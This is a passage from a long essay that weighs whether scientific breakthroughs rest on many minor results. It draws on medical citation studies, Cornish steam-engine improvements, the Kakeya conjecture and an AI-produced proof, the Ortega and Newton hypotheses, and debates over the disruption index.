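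The original study showed signs of the same problem. Comroe and Dripps chose an average of 6.7 key articles from each table of candidates, while their outside reviewers chose 8.4.

Grant's team then switched to citations. They collected papers from 1995 to 1999 on five advances, selected the 5% of works that those papers cited most often, and repeated the procedure until they had four generations. Only 2% to 21% of the papers, depending on the advance, had appeared in journals of basic research, far below the 62%. However, the method classified each paper by its journal, and more than a third of the papers were in journals with no classification. Grant later told Speaking of Research that the measure was too crude. The new method also kept only the most cited papers at each stage, so it discarded minor work, as the old one had.

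### Why a long ancestry proves little

A later study by R. Sanders Williams and colleagues (2015) included far more of the earlier research. It used citations to work backwards from two recent drugs, ipilimumab for certain cancers and ivacaftor for cystic fibrosis. The Gladstone Institutes, the research centre that Williams led, reported that ipilimumab came from the work of 7,000 scientists over 100 years and ivacaftor from that of 2,900 scientists over 60 years. The team also ranked all the scientists in each citation network by influence and found a few "elite performers" who had contributed far more than the rest.

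People can therefore quote the same study for either hypothesis. Williams drew on both, saying that new treatments need a broad base of knowledge as well as special contributions from a few exceptional scientists. The base clearly exists, but it is less clear how much of it the drugs needed, because nearly any piece of modern medicine can be traced to thousands of earlier works if one follows the references far enough. In Grant's study, 321 papers on replacement surfactant, a substance that keeps premature babies' lungs from collapsing, directly cited 5,402 different works in 12,747 references.

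A failed drug can also build on a long line of earlier research. *Importance of scientific collaboration in contemporary drug discovery and development* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2020) included one such drug, bococizumab, in its analysis. Three companies had developed drugs against PCSK9, a protein that affects cholesterol. American regulators approved alirocumab and evolocumab in 2015, but Pfizer withdrew bococizumab in 2016 because it brought patients too little benefit. All three drugs relied on the same genetic discoveries about PCSK9, so those discoveries may have been necessary but cannot explain why only two of the drugs succeeded.

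The networks around the individual drugs differed. Cheng and colleagues counted 403 papers by 1,407 researchers on alirocumab and 400 papers by 1,185 researchers on evolocumab, but only 66 papers by 346 researchers on bococizumab, the drug that failed. They suggest that a narrow group of collaborators may be a warning of failure. One failed drug is weak evidence, and the failure could instead explain the smaller network, because the data went up to 2017 and researchers have more reason to keep studying a drug that doctors prescribe than one that its maker has dropped.

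Tracing a breakthrough back to earlier work also can't show what would have happened without a particular paper. Between 1902 and 1910, the surgeon Alexis Carrel worked out nearly every technique of modern blood-vessel surgery, including a coronary bypass on a dog. He published in English, in journals that surgeons read, and won a Nobel Prize in 1912. Yet Comroe and Dripps found that his work was essentially lost until 1940, and that the classic reports of "new" operations in the 1950s didn't mention it. If surgeons reinvented the techniques independently, they didn't need Carrel's papers, however important those papers look in a history of the subject. If they learned the techniques from colleagues without knowing where they came from, the papers mattered even though the later reports didn't cite them.

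Tracing papers forwards avoids some of these problems because it includes work that led nowhere. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) describes a pilot study that began with 29 papers on diabetes published by George Alberti in 1981. The researchers traced 799 papers that cited the original 29, and another 12,891 that cited those 799. They also had experts rate the papers and interviewed four leading scientists. The three methods gave different results, but Grant interpreted them as showing that basic research could lead to clinical advances and that its contributions were often small and incremental. This somewhat supports the dependence claim, although one professor's papers don't represent ordinary research. A larger sample could show whether important papers cite minor work more than chance would predict, but it would not show that they depended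 on that work.

### From Newcomen's engine to high-pressure steam

Engineers can measure a contribution more directly than medical researchers can, for example by how much work a machine does per tonne of fuel. In 1712, Thomas Newcomen developed a steam engine for draining mines. Steam filled a cylinder and condensed as it cooled, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Newcomen needed what earlier scientists had learned about vacuums and air pressure, but as a commenter on *What do paradigm shifts look like* points out, a science of heat was still more than a century away.

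The engine's great fault was its appetite for coal, since every stroke heated the cylinder and cooled it again. That hardly mattered at a coal mine, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to bring coal by sea from Wales. Engineers there compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water that an engine could raise by one foot on one bushel of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, gives these figures:

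| Engine | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engine improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.45 |
| James Watt's engine, early version | 18 |
| Watt's engine, established design | 26 |
| Cornish engines around 1821, average | 28 |
| Cornish engines around 1821, best | 47 |
| Cornish engines by 1844, average | more than 50 |
| Cornish engines by 1844, best | more than 100 |

Smeaton's improvement was purely incremental. Using a small model, he varied one component at a time until he found the best combination, and the engine he built in 1772 had almost twice the duty of earlier ones. Watt made a larger change to reduce the same waste. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, and he patented this condenser in 1769, three years before Smeaton built his engine. Watt depended on Newcomen's engine and its obvious fault, but there is little sign that he needed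 the latest refinements to it, such as Smeaton's.

Watt's patent lasted until 1800 and covered any engine that used a separate condenser, as well as engines driven by steam pressure rather than atmospheric pressure. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, refused to license it to Cornish engineers who wanted to improve the design. The patent heavily obstructed Jonathan Hornblower's further work on the two-cylinder engine he had developed in 1781.

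High-pressure engines are the best example of a breakthrough that had to wait for small results, but they also had to wait for a patent to expire. As the LessWrong commenter says, they needed stronger metal and more accurate boring. We can't tell whether that or the patent delayed them longer without knowing how good boilers and cylinders were in, say, 1785.

### A monthly journal of small improvements

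Progress didn't resume at once when the patent ended. Cornish mine owners were glad to stop paying Boulton and Watt, and they neglected their engines for about a decade. In 1811, a group of mine managers started a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, that listed each engine's design, operating procedures and duty. They wanted to spread good practice and get the engineers to compete. In 1812, Richard Trevithick built a new type of high-pressure engine and let anyone copy it.

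The improvements that followed were mostly small. Engineers raised the steam pressure and closed the steam valve earlier in the stroke, so that the steam did more of the work by expanding. They enlarged boilers, reduced friction and stopped heat from escaping. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the engines in 1844, found it hard to say exactly when each change had happened or who had made it. Together, the changes after 1821 more than doubled the duty of the best engines. That gain was comparable to the first effect of Watt's condenser, which would probably appear as a jump on a graph of the best duty over time.

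Nuvolari explains why rivals shared their results. Investors usually owned shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mine managers hired engineers one job at a time, so a high figure in the *Reporter* was a good advertisement. The engineers were rewarded partly with reputation, much like the scientists in Boyer's model who publish to get credit. They also mostly stopped patenting. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari calculates that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.38% before 1813 to 0.89% between 1813 and 1852, when Cornish engineers led the field. When James Sims did patent an engine in 1841, other Cornish engineers and mine owners preferred not to adopt it, even though the first one built had the second-best duty in the *Reporter*.

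This is probably the clearest historical case of frequent publication coinciding with measured progress, though it doesn't quite prove that the publishing caused the progress. The *Reporter* began within a year or so of Trevithick's engine, and efficiency rose fastest while copper mining was expanding and owners were buying new engines. The gains slowed after about 1846, although the *Reporter* continued until 1904, so publication couldn't sustain progress once the easier improvements had been made.

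Unlike most journals, the *Reporter* also compared good and bad engines every month on a single measure that its readers cared about. Engineers had no theory for predicting how a design change would affect the duty, so their pooled experience was the best guide available. This strongly supports publishing comparable measurements, but gives much weaker support for publishing small papers whose authors each choose what to measure.

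### Did the engines lead to the theory?

Engineers elsewhere doubted the Cornish figures. In 1838 G.H. Palmer used the accepted theory, which treated heat as a kind of fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. The best Cornish engines were far above that, but Palmer trusted the theory and concluded that the reports must be exaggerated. In Kuhn's terms, routine measurement had exposed an anomaly.

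The French engineer Sadi Carnot had already published the beginnings of a better theory in 1824. Carnot started from existing engines and asked what the best possible engine could do. In modern form, the answer is that the share of heat an engine can turn into work is at most

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

where the temperatures are those of the condenser and the steam, measured from absolute zero. If the condenser is at 40°C, steam at 100°C allows an efficiency of at most 16%, while steam at 150°C allows 26%. Steam in a boiler gets hotter as its pressure rises, which is why the Cornish engineers had been right to raise the pressure.

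So practice came before theory, and theory later helped engineers design new machines such as Rudolf Diesel's engine. Carnot needed somebody to have built real engines before he could develop a theory of ideal ones, but he may not have needed a hundred years of improvements to them.

### When people lacked the right framework

Germ theory, the idea that microbes cause infectious disease, is the usual counterexample. The commenter on *What do paradigm shifts look like* uses it to argue that early successes such as vaccination could stall until microbiologists explained why they worked. About 75 years passed between the cowpox vaccine and germ theory, and during that time many people blamed disease on bad air. The theory let doctors look for other vaccines and, later, antibiotics, and it explained why sanitation worked.

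The same commenter mentions scurvy. People found several ways to prevent it, then forgot many of them because they didn't know why they worked. This shows how easily a small result can be lost without an explanation. But germ theory would not have helped, because scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, so the example supports the need for a framework in general rather than for germ theory in particular.

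Carrel's surgery is a better parallel. By 1912 he could transplant kidneys and limbs in animals and had shown that the surgery itself was fairly easy. But he doubted whether transplants between individuals would ever last, and thought the answer would come only from more fundamental study of how living tissues are related. Small improvements had taken the surgical technique about as far as it could go, and the remaining obstacle was in another field.

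Even germ theory depended on smaller, earlier results. Comroe and Dripps note that the discovery of bacteria had to wait for the microscope. Germ theory is therefore evidence against the idea that better treatments gradually add up to an understanding of disease, but it doesn't show that breakthroughs can happen without earlier work. Other fields alternated between theory and practice. Leo Baekeland invented the plastic Bakelite before chemists could explain its structure, but he used existing chemistry to do it.

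### The Kakeya conjecture

In mathematics, a breakthrough's dependence on a small result is easier to define, because the result can be part of the proof. A Kakeya set is a shape that contains a line segment of length one in every direction. A disc of diameter one is an example, but about a century ago Abram Besicovitch showed that a Kakeya set in the plane can have an area of zero. According to the Kakeya conjecture, such sets are still large in another sense, because in *n*-dimensional space they must have dimension *n*.

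Dimension here measures how a set fills space. Roughly, a set has dimension *d* if covering it with balls of width δ takes about $(1/\delta)^d$ balls as δ gets smaller. A line has dimension one and a solid cube has dimension three, but a complicated set can have a dimension in between.

The conjecture was fairly easy to prove in the plane. Roy Davies's proof is only a couple of pages long, as the mathematician Larry Guth notes. Three dimensions were much harder, and mathematicians progressed through partial bounds. In 1995 Thomas Wolff proved that the dimension must be at least 2.5. About two decades later, Nets Katz and Joshua Zahl raised that bound by a tiny amount. Hong Wang and Zahl then proved the conjecture for "sticky" Kakeya sets, in which segments that point in similar directions also lie close together. In 2025 they proved that every Kakeya set in three dimensions has dimension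 three. *Quanta Magazine* counted the proof among the year's biggest math breakthroughs, according to UBC Mathematics' *Dr. Joshua Zahl Named Among 2025’s Biggest Math Breakthroughs*.

Someone who followed only the bound would have seen almost no progress for 30 years and then a jump from just above 2.5 to 3. They would have missed the sticky case, which was a real step because the final proof relied on it. The tiny improvement in the bound is harder to judge, but it may have mattered mainly because Zahl learned something by working on it.

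Meanwhile, other mathematicians had connected the conjecture to the study of waves. Around 1970 Charles Fefferman used Besicovitch's construction to settle a well-known question in Fourier analysis, which breaks functions up into waves. Similar arguments later showed that several open problems formed a chain, with each implying the next. For example, a proof of Stein's restriction conjecture would also prove the Kakeya conjecture.

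The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is stronger still. Waves can become extremely intense when they focus, as ripples do when they meet in the middle of a pond. According to the conjecture, this can't last, so the focusing averaged over a period of time is much weaker than at the worst moment. Guth, Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019.

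On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension, which also settles the restriction and Kakeya conjectures in every dimension. According to *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), from the technology outlet 爱范儿, the earlier proof of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture could not simply be extended to four or more dimensions. Within two years of that proof, its result had become a special case of the model's more general theorem, which the model proved by a different route.

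The model certainly needed some of the earlier results to settle the Kakeya conjecture, because without the work that linked the problems, a proof of local smoothing would have implied nothing about Kakeya sets. It is less obvious whether the model needed earlier results to prove local smoothing itself. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, identifies the key step as a newly constructed auxiliary equation, which suggests a new idea and not just a longer version of the 2019 argument, but the proof could still use dozens of older theorems.

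Unlike the ancestry of a drug, this can be checked. OpenAI published the proof and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Each step must follow from the axioms or from something already proved, so mathematicians can list exactly which results the proof uses. But the model learned from existing writing, and a failed attempt or a partial bound could have suggested an approach without appearing in the finished proof or on the list. A shorter proof might also not need some of the listed results.

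### Records that may never settle the question

Research on elliptic curves is an example of mathematical progress that may not lead to a breakthrough. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Number theorists look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions. They can combine two such solutions to get another. The rank of the curve is the number of independent solutions that generate infinitely many others. A curve of rank zero has finitely many such solutions.

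Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The record rose quickly, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to *Quanta Magazine*'s *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have an upper limit, and records alone can't prove that they don't. A curve of rank 32 shows only that any limit is at least 32. By contrast, the partial bounds on Kakeya sets had a known target, since a bound of three would have solved the problem. Better searches may give mathematicians examples to learn from, but proving that ranks are unlimited would require an argument that covers infinitely many curves.

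### What counts as a small step

In medicine, a small step is usually a finding, and researchers judge its size by citations or by asking experts. In engineering, it is a change that saves a little fuel, and its size is the amount of fuel saved. In mathematics, it may be a special case, a slightly better bound or a lemma, which is a minor theorem used to prove a larger one. A lemma can be easy to prove and still be essential to the larger proof.

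The steps also depend on each other to different degrees. If a Cornish engineer had missed one way of insulating a boiler, the engine would have burned a little more coal, but most of the other improvements would have worked just as well. Gibbon's machine would have been useless without a way to stop blood clotting, however good the pump was. A mathematical proof depends even more on each step, because one false lemma can invalidate it until somebody repairs the gap or finds a way around it.

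Small steps can therefore be very valuable even when no single one is necessary, as with the Cornish engines. In surgery and mathematics, a few steps may be indispensable while many others contribute nothing to the final result.

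## Do important papers build on the mass of minor ones?

Since the 1970s, researchers have used citation databases to test the Newton and Ortega hypotheses. Historians can trace only a few breakthroughs by hand, but a database lets researchers examine the reference lists of hundreds of thousands of papers. If major advances rest mainly on earlier major advances, as the Newton hypothesis holds, influential papers should mostly cite other influential papers, whereas under the Ortega hypothesis they should also draw heavily on little-known papers.

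Isaac Newton wrote that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The other hypothesis, that great advances grow out of minor results, is named after José Ortega y Gasset, a Spanish philosopher who wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* that experimental science owed much of its progress to "astoundingly mediocre" men. Ortega probably didn't believe the hypothesis himself. He thought that geniuses build mostly on each other's work and create a framework in which commonplace people can do useful, rather mechanical research. His view is closer to Kuhn's normal science than to the Ortega hypothesis.

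### Whose work do physicists cite?

Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole (1972), in *The Ortega Hypothesis*, took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked up who had written the works it cited. According to Nintil, a blog that covers how to fund and organise science, 60% of the citations went to physicists at nine top departments, which employed 21% of the profession. Physicists who had won at least one award made up 26% of the profession and received 70% of the citations. Another 8% or so had more than 60 citations each, and this small group received 43%. (The groups overlap.)

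The Coles also found that less successful papers in *Physical Review* relied on the same elite, so the pattern isn't just eminent physicists citing their friends. Fame doesn't seem to explain it either. Physicists who won a Nobel Prize between 1957 and 1961 averaged 42 citations in the 1961 index, while those who would win one in the next few years averaged 62. If the prize itself attracted citations, the existing winners should have been ahead.

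However, the Coles measured the eminence of authors rather than the importance of papers, so a citation to an eminent physicist's minor result counted as a citation to the elite. The study is good evidence that a minority of physicists wrote most of the work that others used, but weaker evidence that this work consisted of major advances.

### Could science manage with fewer scientists?

The Coles tentatively suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists, because most papers seemed to have little effect. Of the articles that *Physical Review* published in 1963, 80% received four citations or fewer in the 1966 index, and 47% received one or none.

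They knew that important papers also cite some work by scientists outside the elite, but they argued that these scientists have many "functional equivalents", meaning other people who could have done the same work. Replacing Murray Gell-Mann, a leading particle physicist, would be hard, but replacing someone he cited once would be fairly easy. Nintil illustrates the argument with three top researchers who each cite ten papers by ordinary scientists. If there are 100 ordinary scientists and 70 receive no citations, the field could lose those 70 without losing any work the top researchers cited.

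Journalists were less tentative. In *Shoddy research*, a column in *The Spectator*, Dixon (1972) told readers that the Coles had demolished a comforting belief and that many research papers had no readers except their authors. The figures don't establish either claim, because the 1966 index covers only citations made that year, and people can read a paper, or learn from it what not to try, without citing it.

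The argument also has a practical problem, because somebody has to identify the 70 dispensable scientists before they do their work. The Coles thought university departments could recognise talented applicants well enough. They worried more that a smaller profession would put off some very bright people.

Stephen Cole and G.S. Meyer tested the 1972 suggestion in *Little science, big science revisited* (1985). American physics departments hired many more assistant professors in the early 1960s and then cut back sharply. If departments could pick out the best candidates, the smaller groups of new hires should have contained a larger proportion of productive physicists. But the proportion whose work received at least one citation within three years stayed roughly constant. Twice as many new physicists therefore meant about twice as many contributors, and Cole acknowledged that this did not support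 the suggestion.

One citation in three years is a low bar, so the later study doesn't show that hiring more physicists produces more breakthroughs. Many of the people hired had little visible influence. Of those who started between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations over 11 years. Nintil points out that departments could still save money by not hiring these people if anyone could identify them in advance, but the hiring figures suggest that the departments of the time couldn't.

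### A larger test in four fields

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, compared papers rather than people. They took every article and conference paper published in 6,578 journals in 2003 and looked up the works published since 1996 that these papers cited. They sorted both the citing and the cited papers into six classes by the number of citations each received in the five years after publication. The cutoffs between classes were the most-cited 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of papers.

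Bornmann and colleagues reasoned that if the Ortega hypothesis is right, highly cited and moderately cited papers should cite moderately cited work equally often. If the Newton hypothesis is right, papers in the top 1% by citations should cite other top papers more often than ordinary papers do. They also considered Turner and Chubin's "Ecclesiastes hypothesis", that advances are largely a matter of chance. In that case, how highly cited a paper is should be unrelated to how highly cited its references are.

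| Field | Papers from 2003 | Cited papers studied | Share of all references that Scopus covers | References to top 1% papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 248,812 | 3,809,845 | 43% | over 20% |
| Health sciences | 210,758 | 2,373,799 | 31% | over 20% |
| Physical sciences | 366,974 | 3,317,683 | 31% | under 20% |
| Social sciences | 41,095 | 278,146 | 3% | under 10% |

(Scopus is the citation database they used.) Highly cited papers by definition fill a large part of all reference lists, so the last column is weaker support for the Newton hypothesis than it looks. If one paper in a hundred receives 100 citations and the other 99 receive one each, about half of all references go to that one paper, whatever kind of research the citing papers report.

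The real evidence comes from comparing what more and less successful papers cite. In all four fields, papers in the top 1% cited other top papers more than less successful papers did, and moderately cited papers cited more work that was itself moderately cited. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, but much smaller in the physical sciences and especially in the social sciences. On Nintil's reading of the graphs, more than half the references in the top life-science papers were to other papers in the top 1%.

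Bornmann and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weaker results. Scopus covered only 3% of the references in the social sciences, where scholars often publish in books, so much of the important work may be missing. Social scientists also tend to belong to separate schools of thought, whereas biologists share more goals and methods, so they can agree more easily on which papers matter. Poor coverage can't be the whole explanation, since Scopus covered the same share of references in the physical sciences as in the health sciences.

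Authors might also cite famous papers out of laziness. To check this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002. Authors who published in 2003 had mostly finished writing by the end of 2002, so they couldn't have known which of these papers would become famous. The results hardly changed.

This rules out citation counts as the reason, but the authors would still have known who wrote a paper and which journal it was in. Popular topics could also produce the same pattern. If thousands of people start working on one gene, their papers will cite each other and all collect citations, even if none is a great advance.

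Comparing how often top papers and ordinary papers cite minor work doesn't directly test the Ortega hypothesis, which requires that the minor work be necessary. In the invented example of the underwater glue, an inventor who needed six obscure papers might also have cited 40 famous ones. Bornmann and colleagues concede that a notable share of the references in top papers were to moderately cited work, and that nobody knows whether the research could have succeeded without it. They nevertheless suggest concentrating funds on scientists who have already published highly cited papers, particularly in the life and health sciences.

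Another approach is to identify which of a paper's references mattered most. *See further upon the giants* (2022) introduced a method for finding this "giant" and found one for about 95% of papers across disciplines. Relatively few papers served as giants, which again fits the Newton hypothesis, although a paper may also have needed work other than its giant.

### When scientists lost access to the best work

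The First World War came closer to an experiment, because it divided most scientific countries into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers, and scientists in each had trouble getting journals from the other. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, estimate that the share of citations to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to foreign work from before the war didn't fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new work, rather than refusing to cite the enemy.

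They then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had found it at home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from leading research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination. The drop was at least twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

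This is better evidence for the Newton hypothesis than any count of references, because it shows what happened when the best papers became hard to get. But it compared levels of top research with each other and didn't include minor papers. Scientists who lost access to the best foreign work also lost access to conferences and to ordinary papers from the same countries, and those losses may have caused some of the damage.

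### What reference lists leave out

The physicist Samuel Goudsmit objected to the Coles' method soon after their paper appeared. Experimenters depend on instruments and techniques that many people have gradually improved, but they seldom cite those people. Theoretical papers attract more citations because they are relevant to more later work, even though the theories rest on experiments. Counting citations might therefore just favour theorists. Ortega was writing about experimental science, where these missing citations matter most, whereas Newton was a theorist acknowledging other theorists.

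Citations leave out published work too. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, read articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, to identify their influences. They found that the articles did not cite most of these influences and drew extensively on papers that hardly anyone cites. Chhabra and Iyengar (2017), in *How Does Knowledge Come By?*, report that MacRoberts and MacRoberts had found in an earlier study that authors cited less than 30% of their influences.

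The missing citations could have built up as later papers replaced earlier ones in reference lists. Suppose a botanist combines ten local surveys into one map and cites all ten. Later authors use the map and cite only the map. Within a few years the map is highly cited and the surveys look unimportant, although the map would not exist without them. A field that fits the Ortega hypothesis would then look as if it fits the Newton hypothesis.

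Nintil doubts that omissions are this common today and suspects that adding them would help the elite even more. Biologists constantly mention PCR, for example, without citing the paper that introduced it. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured this kind of omission. They used a program to find phrases that specialists associate with a particular discovery, and then counted papers that used the phrase without citing the original work. In physics they found 343 topics with such phrases. On average, the founding papers had almost as many of these hidden citations as ordinary ones. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the idea that the early universe briefly expanded at enormous speed, had nearly nine times as many. (The figures for single papers are provisional, because the program assigns credit to topics.)

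These founding papers were already famous, averaging 434 ordinary citations against 1.4 for physics papers in general. Restoring their missing credit would strengthen the Newton hypothesis. But the program can find an omission only if the discovery has its own catchphrase, and minor improvements, such as a slightly better way of cleaning a vacuum chamber, rarely have one. So Meng and colleagues and the MacRobertses may both be right about the omissions they looked for. Nobody has measured both kinds in the same field, so we can't tell which would change the overall result more.

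Conversely, many citations reflect little or no influence. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had affected their research. They said that 54% had made little or no difference. A cited paper with only one citation had a 6.2% chance of having been a major influence, compared with 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Citation counts therefore understate how much more influence famous papers have than obscure ones.

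They don't show, however, that obscure papers have no influence. Suppose a paper cites 20 works with one citation each and 10 with 1,000 each. At these rates, we would expect about 1.2 major influences from the obscure works and 1.6 from the famous ones. Many small chances can add up to a substantial contribution, although a typical reference list may have a different mix.

Some of a paper's influence also comes from its fame. Authors discover well-known papers earlier in a project and read them more carefully. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some authors the citation counts of their references and hid the counts from others. Authors who saw that a paper had few citations rated its quality lower. If low counts discourage scientists from reading papers carefully, they may overlook useful minor work. Minor work could then have something to offer even if breakthroughs rarely use it.

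Some online projects record contributions too small for a citation. In the Polymath Project, mathematicians try to solve research problems together on public websites. Chhabra and Iyengar cite a study which found that a few participants did most of the work, but that the small contributions from everyone else were very useful. This supports the idea that many people can help with a hard problem, but since the contributions were comments, it doesn't show that each person should publish separately.

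### Measuring whether a paper displaces its sources

Later authors' citations can also show what happened to a paper's sources. The disruption index measures whether authors who cite a paper go on citing the works it was based on. For any paper, let $N_F$ be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, $N_B$ the number that cite both, and $N_R$ the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The index is

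$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

*How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it together with its references, and one cites only the references. The score is $(3-2)/(3+2+1) = 1/6$. A score of 1 means that all the later papers counted cite only the new paper, and a score of -1 means that they all cite it together with its references.

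The index is best known because its average has fallen over the decades, but Yang notes that small changes to a paper's reference list can alter its score considerably. Suppose the author in the example had presented the same ideas but also cited a textbook that all five citing papers cite. The three papers that used to count in the author's favour would now count against, and the score would drop from 1/6 to -5/6, or to something nearer zero if many other papers cite the textbook.

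Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, argue that a high score doesn't mean a paper broke with everything before it. It means that the paper displaced its own most-cited reference. They show that the index is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{d}{1 + 2.5\,C_{\max}/C}$$

where $C$ is the number of citations to the paper, $C_{\max}$ is the number to its most-cited reference, and $d = (N_F - N_B)/(N_F + N_B)$. Suppose 800 later papers cite only the new paper and 200 also cite its references, so that $d$ is 0.6. If its most famous reference has 400 citations, $D$ is 0.3. If that reference has 4,000, $D$ falls to about 0.05. To score highly, a paper has to become more famous than the work it replaces.

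Disruptive papers usually stay close to earlier work in their own field. Among the 2% of papers with the highest disruption scores, Li and colleagues found a 62% chance that a paper and its most-cited reference belonged to the same field, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) found the same pattern of displacement in nine landmark papers that *Nature*'s editors chose for the journal's 150th anniversary. If citations are a fair guide, breakthroughs tend to replace an existing answer to a known problem, even when they draw on a fairly conventional mix of sources.

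### When several people make the same discovery

Robert Merton argued in 1961 that once a field has built up the right knowledge, several people are likely to make the same discovery independently, so most discoveries don't depend on a particular genius. He collected 264 of these "multiples" from 1600 to 1950, and Dean Simonton later spent a decade finding 1,434.

Li and colleagues used the disruption index to search for multiples automatically. They selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a disruption score above 0.2. They treated two of these papers as answers to the same problem if both had the same most-cited reference. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof. Church used a formal language for defining functions, and Turing used an imaginary machine.

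Merton's theory predicts how large these groups should be. If many people work on a problem independently and each has a small chance of solving it, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of one discoverer per discovery, only about one discovery in 270 would have five or more. Li and colleagues found large groups more often than a Poisson distribution predicts. The same was true of Merton's examples, Simonton's, and 880 cases in which researchers had worked out similar protein structures.

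They conclude that discoverers are not independent but that Merton was right to call breakthroughs inevitable. A simpler explanation for the excess of large groups could be that some problems are much riper than others. If a new instrument makes a discovery easy for everybody, many people will make it at once. In either case, the data include only discoveries that somebody made, so they can't show that every possible discovery would have happened on time.

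Sharing a reference also doesn't prove that two papers are separate versions of one discovery. Li and colleagues use the example of DNA, where two 1953 papers, one by Watson and Crick and the other by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, displaced an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's unpublished data, so the two papers were hardly independent. It's also unclear whether either group needed Pauling and Corey's paper, since both rejected its model.

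Church and Turing, who solved the decision problem independently, are a better case. If either had never worked on it, mathematicians would still have had an answer at about the same time. Both drew on the mathematical logic of the 1930s, so independent discoveries like theirs suggest that a field's accumulated knowledge matters more than any one discoverer.

The Coles argued for a smaller profession on the grounds that ordinary scientists are replaceable and people like Gell-Mann are much less so. That argument is weaker if different scientists often make the same breakthrough independently, because then many leading scientists are replaceable too. But a replaceable scientist can still do work that somebody has to do.

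Multiples don't show that the shared knowledge came from minor papers. Li and colleagues find them by looking for a shared most-cited reference, so the groundwork they detect is nearly always a prominent paper. Church and Turing would appear in the data as the same pair whether they each needed dozens of lesser results in logic or hardly anything besides Gödel's.

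## Do more papers bring more breakthroughs?

Researchers have to write, review and sort through small papers, including those that never contribute to a breakthrough, and could have spent that time on something else. The practice claim, that publishing many small results is healthy for science, therefore depends partly on what happened to breakthroughs as the number of papers grew.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

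Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the disruption index for about 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010. A paper scored high if work published in the next five years cited it without citing its sources. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences, with the steepest drop in the early decades. American patents also became less disruptive.

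The language of titles changed in the same direction, from verbs such as "produce" and "determine" toward verbs such as "improve" and "enhance". The number of different words divided by the total number of words also fell by at least three quarters in every broad field. That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because a larger collection of titles naturally repeats more words.

Park and colleagues attribute the decline partly to narrower reading. Scientists increasingly cite the same famous papers, their own earlier work and older research, and papers that cite this way tend to be less disruptive.

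An important paper can have a low score, because the index separates work that replaces its sources from work that builds on them, and a breakthrough can do either. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scored 0.62, but Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper scored -0.22 because its method for calculating electronic structure, which also won a Nobel Prize, made the theorems behind it more useful. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that Casadevall and Fang left off their list of revolutions, scored -0.55.

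### Missing references and longer reference lists

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to papers for which a database lists no references. With no references listed, no later paper can be counted as citing the same sources, so a single citation gives such a paper the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. A bug in plotting software hid 972,161 papers with that score from one of Park's graphs, but the averages still included them.

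A few of these papers can change the average a lot. Suppose a database has 1,000 papers from 1950, of which 300 have no recorded references and the rest average 0.02. The overall average is about 0.31. If only ten of 1,000 papers from 2010 have no recorded references and the rest still average 0.02, the overall average is 0.03, a 90% fall caused entirely by better record-keeping.

When Holst and colleagues removed the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also looked up a random sample of the papers with no recorded references, and 93% had references in the original. They concluded that Park's graphs mostly show improvements in the databases.

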